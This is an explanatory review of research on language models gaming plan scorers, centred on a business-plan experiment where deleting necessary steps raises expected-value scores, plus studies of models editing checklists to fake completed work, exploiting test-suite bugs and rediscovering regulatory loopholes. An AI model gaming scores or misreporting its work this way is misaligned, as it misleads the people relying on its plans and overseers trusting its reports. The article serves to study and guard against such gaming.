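# Do language models game the scorers that rate their plans?

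## What is a plan scorer, and what counts as gaming one?

A plan scorer takes a plan and returns a number for how good it is. The scorer can be a spreadsheet formula, a set of software tests, or a second AI model that acts as a judge. Developers use scorers to choose among plans written by language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because a model can write versions of a plan much faster than a person can read them. A language model may raise the score by improving the plan, or it may do so through an error in the scorer, leaving the plan unchanged or making it worse.

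Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, tried this with business plans for new ventures. Each plan was a chain of steps from the company's present position to a distant goal, and each step had a cost and a probability of success. A program combined these with the value of the goal to calculate the plan's expected value in dollars, which was its score. Manchuliantsau gave a language model each plan and told it to improve the score. The model could merge, add or remove steps, but it could not set the numbers, which the program recalculated for each version. For most of the 26 plans, the model soon produced a version that scored higher than the original but claimed progress that none of its listed steps would bring about.

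Suppose a hypothetical medical-device company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell anything. Deleting the approval step from the plan's text removes that step's cost and risk of failure from the calculation but leaves in the revenue from sales. The score goes up, even though the company still needs the approval.

The experiment used only one scorer and 26 plans, and Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of the remedy the paper proposes. It is still an unusually clear case, because anyone can check the formula's arithmetic.

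### Planner, scorer and target

The planner is the system that writes and revises the plan. It was a language model in the business experiment and a game-playing program or simulated robot in many older experiments. The scorer gives each plan a number. The target is the real quality or outcome that the number stands in for, such as whether the company ends up making money.

Developers rarely optimise for the target directly, because they usually see it met too late or too rarely for it to guide them. In NetHack, a dungeon game used in AI research, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and get out again. Programs almost never manage this and would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so developers commonly train them on the in-game score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a casebook of surprising AI behaviour, reports that many of the high-scoring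 programs at a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The problem is worse for a business plan, because its outcome may be years away.

Checking whether the target changed therefore requires a held-out measure, which is a separate measurement of the target that the planner never sees or optimises against. This measure is also only an approximation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that "true" quality is an idealisation. Researchers use independently written tests or expert review in its place, and they should say what those measure.

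A scorer is fixed if it stays the same while the planner optimizes against it. If people repair the scorer between rounds, the planner may face a new problem each round, so Wahi treats the two cases separately.

How a scorer goes wrong depends on how it works. A scorer that is a formula goes wrong by leaving things out. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The cars were scored on average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. They learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway traffic moving freely while the vehicles on the ramps stood still.

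A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's judgements to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It typically errs by rewarding a feature that merely accompanied the good answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may score length itself, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, describes a case from OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models that learned from it started mentioning them.

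A test suite runs a program and counts the tests it passes. It checks only what someone thought to test, and the scoring code can itself contain bugs. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting such bugs instead of solving the problem.

A language-model judge scores a plan against a written rubric. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such judges have blind spots and linguistic biases, and text that plays to those biases scores higher. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of outputs that passed a judge's check on their stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the outputs were no more precise at identifying defects than before.

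A simulator runs the plan in an artificial world and measures what happens, and its results are wrong wherever that world differs from the real one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated running robot that learned to turn cartwheels and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Sometimes a scoring rule that looks harmless can be gamed because of the environment it is used in. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained to maximize points found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored about 20% above the human average. Dharna and colleagues think it would probably not have learned to circle if the designers had laid out the course a little differently.

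### Three ways of searching for a higher score

Search is any process that produces many candidate plans and keeps or reinforces those that score well. It becomes more intense with more candidates, more rounds or stricter selection.

The simplest form is best of N, in which the planner writes N plans independently, the scorer rates them all, and the user takes the one with the highest score. The planner doesn't learn from the scores and needs no information about how the scorer works. Suppose each draw has probability q of producing a plan that exploits a flaw in the scorer, and such a plan always outscores plans that don't. The chance that best of N returns an exploiting plan is then 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 0.5%, the figure for the rarest output in a worked example by Wahi, that chance is about 5% with 10 draws, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000.

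In revision over several rounds, the planner instead writes a plan, receives its score, and uses that score to write the next plan. Manchuliantsau's planner had five rounds. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues give the example of a language model whose job is to raise engagement on Twitter. It may look up its earlier tweets and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The harm from one such loop may be limited to one piece of text, but if the rounds revise a stored prompt, any shortcut becomes part of the instructions that the system applies to every later task.

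Reinforcement learning changes the planner itself. The planner makes many attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Behaviour that was very rare before training can become routine, and it carries over to new tasks. Reinforcement learning produced the behaviour of both the circling boat and the cars on the on-ramps.

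Reinforcement learning can change the model the most of these methods, but that does not necessarily make it the most dangerous. Wahi gives a counterexample in which a method that moves far from the model's original behaviour has less room for gaming than one that barely moves. The scorer overrates something the model already did a third of the time, and the small move happens to go towards it.

### When a score gain counts as gaming

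A score gain is gaming when the target does not rise to match and a flaw in the scorer, called a loophole, explains the difference. If the target rises along with the score, the gain is an honest improvement. One revision can contain both, for example if it switches to a cheaper supplier (an honest improvement) and leaves out a needed approval (gaming).

If the score and the target share a scale, we can check whether their gains match by subtracting one from the other. Usually they do not, so we have to compare the gains with how the score and target moved together before anyone optimised. A constant error does no harm. A scorer that rates every plan ten points too high still puts the plans in the right order, as Wahi notes, so picking the best of more candidates will not systematically make the result worse.

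Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition of hacking. It starts from a base policy, meaning an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. The score has to correlate with true quality in the situations that behaviour leads to. If it doesn't, it was never a reasonable stand-in, and bad results from optimising it are not hacking. Optimisation also has to leave true quality lower than the base policy achieved, so a mediocre result is not enough. The on-ramp cars easily meet this definition, because their total commuting time was about 25 times worse than with ordinary driving. The prompt that copied a judge's vocabulary would not meet it, because the evidence is only that its outputs were no better at finding defects. For plans, the looser definition seems more useful, because a founder who acts on a higher score for an unchanged plan has a problem even if the plan has not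 got worse.

A plan can score too high by chance, which can look like gaming. Any imperfect scorer overrates some plans, and the plan with the top score tends to be one of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone. It distinguishes this from extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leads to cases in which the old correlation no longer holds, as it did with the on-ramps. Unlike a loophole, a lucky overestimate has no particular feature behind it that a planner could use again on the next plan.

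Incompetence can look much like gaming from outside. Suppose a model has to write a sorting routine, which the scorer tests on ten lists. One version sorts properly but crashes on an empty list, which was not among the ten. Another has the ten expected answers copied into it. Both get full marks and both fail on other lists, but the version with the copied answers passes only because the test is so narrow. Many cases fall in between. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) even counts overfitting, in which a model fits its practice data too closely and does worse on new data, as an instance of Goodhart's law.

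That law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"; Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, made the underlying point about British monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on university audit. ("Target" in the adage means whatever people aim at, which for a planner is the score.)

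Reward hacking is the most common of several names for gaming in the literature. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and reward tampering among its synonyms and related terms. Usage is inconsistent. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking. Reward tampering means interfering with the machinery that produces the score, such as the memory that stores it. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

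Calling something gaming does not imply intent. The NetHack programs killed monsters on level two without any awareness that anyone disapproved. Intent is harder to rule out for recent language models, since the ones METR tested showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users wanted.

### Existence, discovery and regularity

Writers on the subject often conflate three questions: whether a scorer has a loophole, whether a planner finds it unprompted, and whether this happens systematically.

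Skalse and colleagues address only whether loopholes exist. They call a scorer hackable if, for some two ways of behaving, one gets the higher score but the other is better by the true measure. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A scorer that counts only the attic gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner values the second option at 2. A scorer that ignores only the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of any two options, so some omissions are safe. But if the robot may also mix its options at random in any proportion, the only safe scorers are those that rank everything exactly as the owner does and those that give everything the same score. In principle, nearly every scorer therefore has a loophole, so finding that one exists is weak evidence about what an actual planner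 will do.

Planners do not always exploit the flaws in a score. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which Alexander Pan and others deliberately built imperfect scores for several simulated environments. Optimising those scores produced reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A planner finds a loophole unprompted if nobody told it that the loophole exists or how it works. This is true even if the planner was told to aim for a high score and allowed to take the action that exploits the loophole. In the prompt, Manchuliantsau expressly allowed the model to remove steps but did not tell it that removing one could raise the score. Exploiting this counts as unprompted discovery, though of a milder kind than breaking a rule.

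Calling gaming systematic is a much stronger claim. The gaming must recur across different plans. It must occur more often than chance would produce, which requires a comparison, such as with random edits or a planner that never sees the score. It must also have a known relation to the amount of search, so that someone who doubles the candidates or the rounds can roughly predict the share of gamed plans. A casebook like that of Dharna and colleagues cannot establish that gaming is systematic, because its editors picked the cases for being surprising and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The 26 business plans are better evidence of recurrence, but with a single scorer and at most five rounds each, they provide little evidence of how gaming grows with search.

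## How can leaving out a necessary step raise a plan's score?

Deleting the approval step from the medical-device company's plan raised the score because the calculation no longer included the cost and risk of approval but still counted the revenue. The formula in Manchuliantsau's scoring program determines how large such a gain is and when a deletion lowers the score instead.

### The staged expected value

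The scorer works backwards from the goal. Suppose a plan has n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Step i costs c_i and succeeds with probability p_i, and reaching the goal is worth V. Write R_i for the value of everything from step i onwards. Then

R_i = −c_i + p_i R_(i+1), with R_n = V.

The company pays the cost of step i for a chance p_i of getting the value of the rest of the plan. Once the last step has succeeded, that value is V. The plan's score is R_0, its value before the first step. The company pays for a later step only if the earlier ones have succeeded, as Manchuliantsau (2026) notes in *From Checker to Forecaster*, a companion paper on the same scorer.

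This is ordinary investment arithmetic, and Manchuliantsau doesn't claim it is new. Companies use a version called expected commercial value to choose between development projects. AccountingTools describes the calculation for a two-stage project in *How are R&D funding decisions made?* The company multiplies the project's net present value by the chance of commercial success and subtracts the cost of commercialisation. It then multiplies the result by the chance of technical success and subtracts the cost of development. This is the formula above with n = 2. Cooper, who writes on new-product development, argues that spending money one stage at a time reduces risk and so makes a project worth more, and that most financial calculations ignore this.

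The drug industry uses the same logic, and also discounts future income for the delay. *Assessing the Early Economic Feasibility of a Curative Gene Therapy* (Imre, Nagy and Hren, 2026) valued a treatment for multiple sclerosis this way. Its model had four points at which development could fail, which left a 10.1% chance of reaching the market. The model estimated a loss of $223.8 million.

### What deleting a step does to the score

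The hypothetical medical-device company from earlier now has a three-step plan. Developing the device costs $1 million and succeeds with probability 0.5. Getting the regulator's approval costs $2 million and succeeds with probability 0.4. Launching costs $3 million and succeeds with probability 0.5, and a successful launch is worth $40 million.

The calculation works backwards from the launch stage, which is worth −3 + 0.5 × 40 = 17. The plan from approval onwards is worth −2 + 0.4 × 17 = 4.8, and the whole plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 1.4. Deleting the approval step, so that development leads straight to the launch, raises the score to −1 + 0.5 × 17 = 7.5, a gain of 6.1.

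The general result takes only a few lines. Let k be the deleted step. With the step in place, a company that has finished step k − 1 holds something worth R_k = −c_k + p_k R_(k+1). After the deletion it holds R_(k+1) directly, because the edited plan describes step k − 1 as ending where step k used to end. The difference is

R_(k+1) − R_k = c_k + (1 − p_k) R_(k+1).

The company gets this extra value only if it completes all the earlier steps, so we multiply it by their probabilities. The costs of the earlier steps are the same in both versions and cancel. Therefore

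change in score = (p_0 × p_1 × … × p_(k−1)) × [c_k + (1 − p_k) R_(k+1)].

The term c_k is the saved cost of the omitted step, and (1 − p_k) R_(k+1) is the risk no longer counted. With the step in place, the company had a chance 1 − p_k of losing everything that came afterwards. In the example, the saved cost adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the score and the uncounted risk adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 17 = 5.1, which together make up the 6.1 increase.

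Risk can matter just as much in a real valuation. When Imre and colleagues set every chance of success in their gene-therapy model to 100%, a $223.8 million loss became a $259.2 million gain. They did this openly, as an alternative way of handling risk, and raised the discount rate to 20% to compensate. At 30%, the project lost money again. Deleting a step from a plan removes its risk without any such compensation.

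A deletion can also lower the score. If p_k is below 1 and none of the earlier probabilities is zero, the change is positive exactly when

R_(k+1) > −c_k / (1 − p_k).

Deleting a step therefore lowers the plan's score only if the rest of the plan is worth less than some negative threshold. In that case, the chance that step k fails helps the company, because a failure there avoids the later losses. For the approval step, the threshold is −2 / 0.6, or about −3.3. The table shows what happens as the launch gets more expensive.

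| Cost of launch | Value of the plan after approval | Score with approval step | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1.4 | 7.5 | +6.1 |
| 22 | −2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| 30 | −10 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

At a launch cost of 22, the rest of the plan loses money, but leaving out approval saves more than that loss, so the deletion still raises the plan's score. At a launch cost of 30, the deletion lowers the score.

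### The 57 deletions

Manchuliantsau tried all 57 allowed deletions in the 26 plans, holding all the other numbers fixed. The rules protected the first step, which starts from the company's present position, and the last, which reaches the goal. The program's scores matched the formula every time, to within about two millionths of a cent, and the threshold correctly showed whether each deletion would raise or lower the score.

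The match is expected because the formula is an algebraic identity, but it confirms that the program computes what it should. How often deleting a step raised the score is more informative, because that depends on the costs and probabilities of these particular plans. Of the 57 deletions, 27 raised the score and 30 lowered it, but every plan had at least one that raised it.

In each of the 26 plans, the score rose when Manchuliantsau removed the second-to-last step, which was the last one the rules allowed to be removed. Only one plan also gained from an earlier deletion. This makes sense given the threshold. Near the end of a plan, the company has only one more cost to pay before it can collect V, so the rest of the plan tends to be valuable. Earlier, several large costs may remain, and the rest of the plan can have a negative value.

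The 30 deletions that lowered the score may make the scorer look safer than it is. In each case, a company that had just completed the deleted step would have done better to give up than to carry on, but the formula assumes it carries on. Real-options valuation, which WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* describes as well suited to early and mid-stage biotech projects, includes the freedom to continue, delay or abandon. The simplest way to add the freedom to abandon is to replace any negative R_i with zero. R_(k+1) can then never be negative, so deleting a step can never lower the score, and the planner would run no risk by leaving one out. Those 30 deletions would leave the score unchanged. Some of the gains would also disappear, because a plan that loses money both before and after the deletion would score zero both times.

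In an earlier test, Manchuliantsau made two shortened versions of every plan, one without its most expensive removable step and one without a removable step chosen at random. The program recalculated the costs and probabilities of each shortened plan instead of holding them fixed. In both sets, 21 of the 26 shortened plans scored at least as high as the originals. Five plans, each with five steps, seemed not to benefit from losing a step. Before running the full sweep, Manchuliantsau registered the prediction that only these five would have no deletion that raised the score, but all five had one.

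The recalculation explains the discrepancy. In 26 of the 52 shortened plans, the scorer left the costs and probabilities of the remaining steps unchanged, and the score always moved in the direction the formula gives. In the other 26 it changed them, and the score moved the opposite way in 16. The scorer uses reference tables for different types of step. After a deletion, the step before the gap is described as achieving more than it did before, so the scorer may assign it new numbers. If these are unfavourable enough, they outweigh the gain from the deletion. In the medical-device example, if the scorer gave going straight from development to launch a cost of 5 and a success probability of 0.2, the score would be −5 + 0.2 × 17 = −1.6, which is lower than the original 1.4. If it instead put the joined step in a favourable category, the gain would grow.

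In the earlier test, the deletions raised only one plan in each of the two sets from a negative score to zero or above, so they would rarely have changed the decisions of an investor who funds every plan with a non-negative score. They are more likely to affect an investor who picks the highest-scoring of several plans, because any gain in score can change the ranking.

### Where the error lies

Deleting a necessary step raises a plan's expected value because the plan keeps the final value but drops work needed to earn it. Shortening the description does not in itself raise the score. Suppose an editor merges development and approval into one step and counts both steps' costs and probabilities correctly. The merged step costs 1 for development plus, half the time, 2 for approval, for an average of 2. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the score is −2 + 0.2 × 17 = 1.4, the same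 as before. Merging any two neighbouring steps in any plan this way also leaves the score unchanged.

The shortened plan's actual value depends on how the company uses it. If the company seeks approval anyway, the plan is still worth 1.4. If it follows the text literally, it spends 1 on development and, half the time, another 3 on launching a device that it is not allowed to sell, for an expected loss of 2.5. The scorer's estimate is 7.5 in both cases.

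The formula correctly values the plan it receives, but every omission raises the score as long as the rest of the plan is worth having. Selecting plans for higher scores therefore favors those with omissions. A cruder scorer that simply multiplied the steps' probabilities together would have the same problem, because removing any uncertain step would raise the score. Manchuliantsau calculates that product only as a diagnostic, partly because it depends so mechanically on the number of steps.

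Sometimes, though, deleting a step is right. Suppose the middle step was to get a certificate that no regulator or customer had ever asked for, and the company had planned to give up if it didn't get one. Removing that step really does raise the plan's value from 1.4 to 7.5. The costs, probabilities and final value are the same as in the approval example, so the formula gives the same gain of 6.1, and a scorer given only those numbers can't distinguish the two cases.

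A step can also be useful without being necessary. Say the middle step is a pilot study, and the 60% of products that fail it would also have failed at launch. Without the pilot, the company launches every device it develops, and the launch succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The launch stage is then worth −3 + 0.2 × 40 = 5, and the whole plan −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5. Dropping the pilot is a real improvement of 0.1, because the study costs slightly more than it saves in failed launches. The scorer would still report a gain of 6.1, because it leaves the launch's chance of success at 0.5, which applies only to products that have passed the pilot.

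### Shortening a plan in classical planning

Classical planning is a branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions in a fully described world. Its researchers have studied how to shorten plans since the early 1990s, and they avoid dropping necessary steps by checking that the shortened plan still works. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold when it is reached and the goal holds at the end. A plan reduction is a valid plan with some actions removed, and it must still be valid for the same goal.

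*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example with four blocks on a table and a mechanical arm that can hold one block at a time. The goal is to put block B on block A. A wasteful plan picks up C, stacks it on D, picks up B and stacks it on A. The first two actions can be removed, but only together, because without the first the arm has no C to stack, and without the second it is still holding C and can't pick up B. Testing actions one at a time would therefore make all four seem necessary.

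*Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes an algorithm, Action Elimination, that avoids this problem. It tentatively removes one action, then every later action whose preconditions no longer hold. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it restores the removed actions and tries the next action in the plan. If the description of the world made approval a precondition of selling, deleting the approval step would fail this test, because the launch would be removed too and the plan would no longer reach its goal.

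Many plans contain steps that can be deleted legitimately. In *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023) examined 700 plans written by planning programs and reduced the cost of 283 of them without making the plans invalid. The average reduction in those 283 plans was 5.4%. The 2025 article mentions a more extreme case, in which 55% of the actions in one planner's plans for a hiking problem were redundant. A scorer that penalised every deletion would also discourage these legitimate improvements.

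Sometimes a plan has to give up part of its goal, for example after a budget cut. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) study how to choose what to drop. They give each goal a value and score the shortened plan only on the goals it still reaches. In their small example, one action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1. A second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2, but it can't start until the first is done. With a budget of 10, the best valid plan keeps only the first action and scores 1. If the scoring ignored the dependency, dropping the first action and keeping the second would score 2, even though that plan couldn't be carried out.

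Finding the cheapest valid reduction can take a lot of computing, but checking a proposed one is quick. For business plans, the description of the world is harder to supply than the computing. In the blocks example, the description already includes the rule that the arm must be empty before it can pick anything up. For a new venture, someone would first have to write down that sales require approval, along with every other dependency that a planner might leave out.

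## Do language models find loopholes in plan scorers without being told?

Each of the 26 business plans had at least one step whose deletion raised the score, so any planner could have found the loophole. Evidence on whether language models find such loopholes without being told goes back to 2024.

### The 2024 experiments

Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning could teach a program to exploit its score. In 2024 several groups tested whether a language model would do the same within one conversation, with its weights fixed. The Twitter experiment by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others, mentioned earlier, used simulated readers, and the toxicity they found was a side effect of raising the score rather than a sign that the score had stopped measuring engagement.

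In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's ratings of essay quality with human ratings, starting from 23 college application essays. The same model played both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version against the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising by the end.

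Nobody told the author model to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but the essays themselves may not have contained anything that would fool a judge. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that scored them without seeing the conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation seems to have come from the conversation that author and judge shared, because the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. A judge whose scores change with the conversation isn't really a fixed scorer, even if its weights stay the same.

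*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with a fixed reward. In the main task, a model had a checklist of research jobs that it had not done, and it could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make them look done. After a failed attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again in the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 runs.

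That is only about ten runs, but extra attempts alone can't explain them. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a chance of at most about 0.03% per attempt, so ten independent attempts would include a success at most about 0.3% of the time. More capable models needed fewer rounds of reflection, and the highest rate among them was 97%.

However, these tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward. The prompt said it was too late to do the unfinished jobs. If a model keeps getting low rewards for honest reports and somebody keeps asking how it could do better, it has few other options. In the business-plan experiment, by contrast, the model could at least in principle raise the score by improving the plan.

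### Five rounds on a business plan

Manchuliantsau based the 26 plans on companies that went through Y Combinator, a start-up programme, between 2012 and 2014. A language model turned an anonymised description of each company into a chain of steps. The planner, also a language model, then had five rounds to revise each plan. Its only feedback was the new score, which the program returned after each revision.

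The prompt began "Improve this route's staged score" and required the model to keep the plan's final goal. It allowed the model to remove steps but gave no indication that this could raise the score, or that a shortened plan might contain an uncovered change, meaning progress stated in the plan without the work needed to achieve it.

The prompt therefore supplied both halves of the loophole, and all the model had to discover was that removing steps while keeping the goal paid off. Manchuliantsau reports these results:

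| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Plans for which the model found a higher-scoring version with an uncovered change | 21 of 26 |
| Revisions that deleted or merged steps | 74 of 130 |
| Revisions that raised the score | 54 of 130 |
| Score-raising revisions that the author's detector flagged | 53 of 54 |
| Score-raising revisions that a separate structural measure flagged | 9 of 54 |
| Plans with an honest improvement by a strict test | 1 of 26 |

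The model usually found the gamed version on its first or second revision. More than half of its revisions failed to raise the score, but when the score did rise, the detector nearly always flagged an uncovered change in the revised plan.

Finding the loophole may have taken very little insight. Manchuliantsau's single random deletions, described earlier, also left 21 of the 26 plans scoring at least as high as before. The two counts of 21 aren't directly comparable, because the random test forced a deletion and counted ties. Still, a planner that understood the scorer should do better than a single random deletion.

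A fairer control would have been random edits over five rounds, which Manchuliantsau didn't run. A rough calculation suggests that random edits could have matched the model's 21. The plans had about two removable steps each, and in 25 of the 26, exactly one deletion raised the score when the other numbers stayed fixed. Five random single-step deletions from the original plan would include that one 97% of the time if the plan has two removable steps, and 87% of the time if it has three. These percentages are only a guide, because in the experiment the program recalculated the costs and probabilities after each edit.

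This weakens the case that the model worked out how to exploit the formula. It matters less to someone who wants to use the revised plans, because a gamed plan is just as bad if the model found the loophole by accident. They need to know whether ordinary revision for a higher score produces gamed plans.

The detector raises a more serious doubt. It uses a language model to convert each plan into a record of the company's state before and after every step. Ordinary code then checks whether the listed work covers each change. The detector flagged none of the 26 original plans, but Manchuliantsau concedes that an unedited plan matches its own record partly by construction, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms on rewritten plans. If the model legitimately merged two steps and described the combined work in new words, the detector might flag the result. The paper doesn't report how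 often the detector flagged the 76 revisions that didn't raise the score. If it flagged nearly all of those too, flagging 53 of the 54 that did would be weak evidence of where the gains came from.

The structural measure doesn't depend on the detector's record. It checks whether a revised plan skips part of the original chain, and it flagged nine of the 54 score-raising revisions. Those nine came from at most nine plans, about a third of the set. The measure may miss plans that keep a step's name but remove its content, so the number of gamed revisions could well be higher than nine. It is hard to say how much higher without people reading the 54 revisions.

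Only one plan improved honestly, perhaps because the model found it easier to exploit the loophole than to improve the plans. Or the scorer may have left few honest ways to raise the score, since the model couldn't set any of the numbers. But having few honest options can't be the whole explanation, because 13 of the 26 plans improved by the same strict test in a second run, where the model also received the detector's objections.

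The experiment is also small. The 21 of 26 has a 95% interval of 62% to 92% from chance variation alone, and all the plans came from one scorer and one kind of business. The planner belonged to the same model family that wrote the original plans. Manchuliantsau also declared a commercial interest in the remedy, which would benefit from a high count of uncovered changes, but registered the analysis in advance and published the unflattering nine of 54. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

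### Rediscovering loopholes that regulators have closed

One way to avoid relying on an author's own detector is to use loopholes that other people have already identified. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, did this with real regulations. They took 32 sets of rules that had been amended after their loopholes became public, removed the amendments, and turned the older versions into simulated environments. They added 20 environments with planted loopholes and another 20 that moved the same loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, for 72 in total.

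In each environment, the planner read the rules and a list of how many points each outcome was worth, then wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, whose weights and instructions stayed the same, served as the simulator. It matched the plan to a list of possible actions, worked out the consequences from a separate set of rules and added up the points. The planner could not see the list of actions or this second set of rules.

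In one environment, about airline tickets, the traveller gets one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. After training, the planner recommended "hidden city" ticketing, buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would travel on to the final city, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments on record for these rules.

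Liu and colleagues compared four search methods, each limited to 60 plans per environment. Reinforcement learning trained the planner over ten rounds of six plans. Best of N drew all 60 plans from the untrained model in a single pass. Iterative prompting ran in rounds without training, and evolutionary search combined and altered high-scoring plans. The table shows the average percentage of known amendments for which at least one plan exploited the loophole that the amendment closed.

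| Method | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N, no training | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the trained model found 61.25% of the historical loopholes, but the 53.75% that the untrained model found just by writing 60 plans may be more informative about unprompted discovery. Training added 7.5 percentage points, which is less than one extra loophole for a set of rules with ten amendments, such as the airline one. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one.

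Training can still teach a more general skill. At its best checkpoint, a planner trained only on the historical rules scored more than 15 points higher on both planted sets than planners trained directly on them, though picking the best checkpoint inflates that gap somewhat. Liu and colleagues also trained four other openly available models, which found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes.

These figures depend on a language-model judge, which compared each amendment with the plans and counted a match when a plan exploited the weakness that the amendment closed. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments, half of which the judge had labelled as matches. They agreed on 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. The judge's labels agreed with the final ones on 93 pairs.

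Three of the seven errors were false matches. In one, the plan removed pre-ticked consent boxes, which is what the amendment required. In the other four, the judge missed a loophole because the plan relied on a condition that the amendment removed without naming it. An amendment counts as found if any plan matches it, so occasional false matches raise the percentages for every method, but they are unlikely to account for a result above 50%. A broad plan like the airline one can also match many amendments. The first loophole plan from best of N covered a third of the known amendments on average.

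A match shows that a plan exploited a known weakness, but it doesn't show that the planner worked it out from the rules. Loopholes that regulators have closed tend to be well documented, so a language model may have read about them in training. It may well have read about hidden-city ticketing, for example. The invented worlds, such as a magical academy, partly address this because their loopholes haven't been in the news. The untrained model found more of the planted loopholes there than in the realistic versions, so it wasn't just remembering particular regulations. It could still have recognised a familiar pattern, such as a rule with a threshold that people can stay just below. Liu and colleagues based the planted loopholes on a list of ten such patterns.

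### How much did the rule prompts give away?

Nobody told the planners to look for loopholes, and they never saw the historical amendments that Liu and colleagues used to grade them. They did see the full scoring rubric, which in a social-media environment, for example, gave a point per 1,000 views and deducted 100 for a suspended account. The business-plan model saw only the resulting score. A planner that can read the rubric can look for a gap between the points and the purpose of the rules before writing anything.

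During reinforcement learning, the prompt also contained a growing list of closed loopholes. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, another model wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt. A plan that broke any of these rules earned nothing, and a plan that beat the best score so far earned a bonus. After the first round, the planner's prompt described earlier exploits and the bonus gave it a strong incentive to find new ones, so the later discoveries can hardly be called fully unprompted.

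The best-of-N result avoids most of this problem. The model wrote those 60 plans in a single pass, so it never saw a list of its own closed loopholes, and the scorer was fixed. Iterative prompting showed the untrained model the growing list but found fewer historical loopholes (42.81%) than best of N, so the list alone evidently didn't lead the model to the answers. The rubric is harder to rule out as a hint, because every method had it. None of the four methods asked for a plan that respected the purpose of the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these loopholes would appear in plans written without a score in mind.

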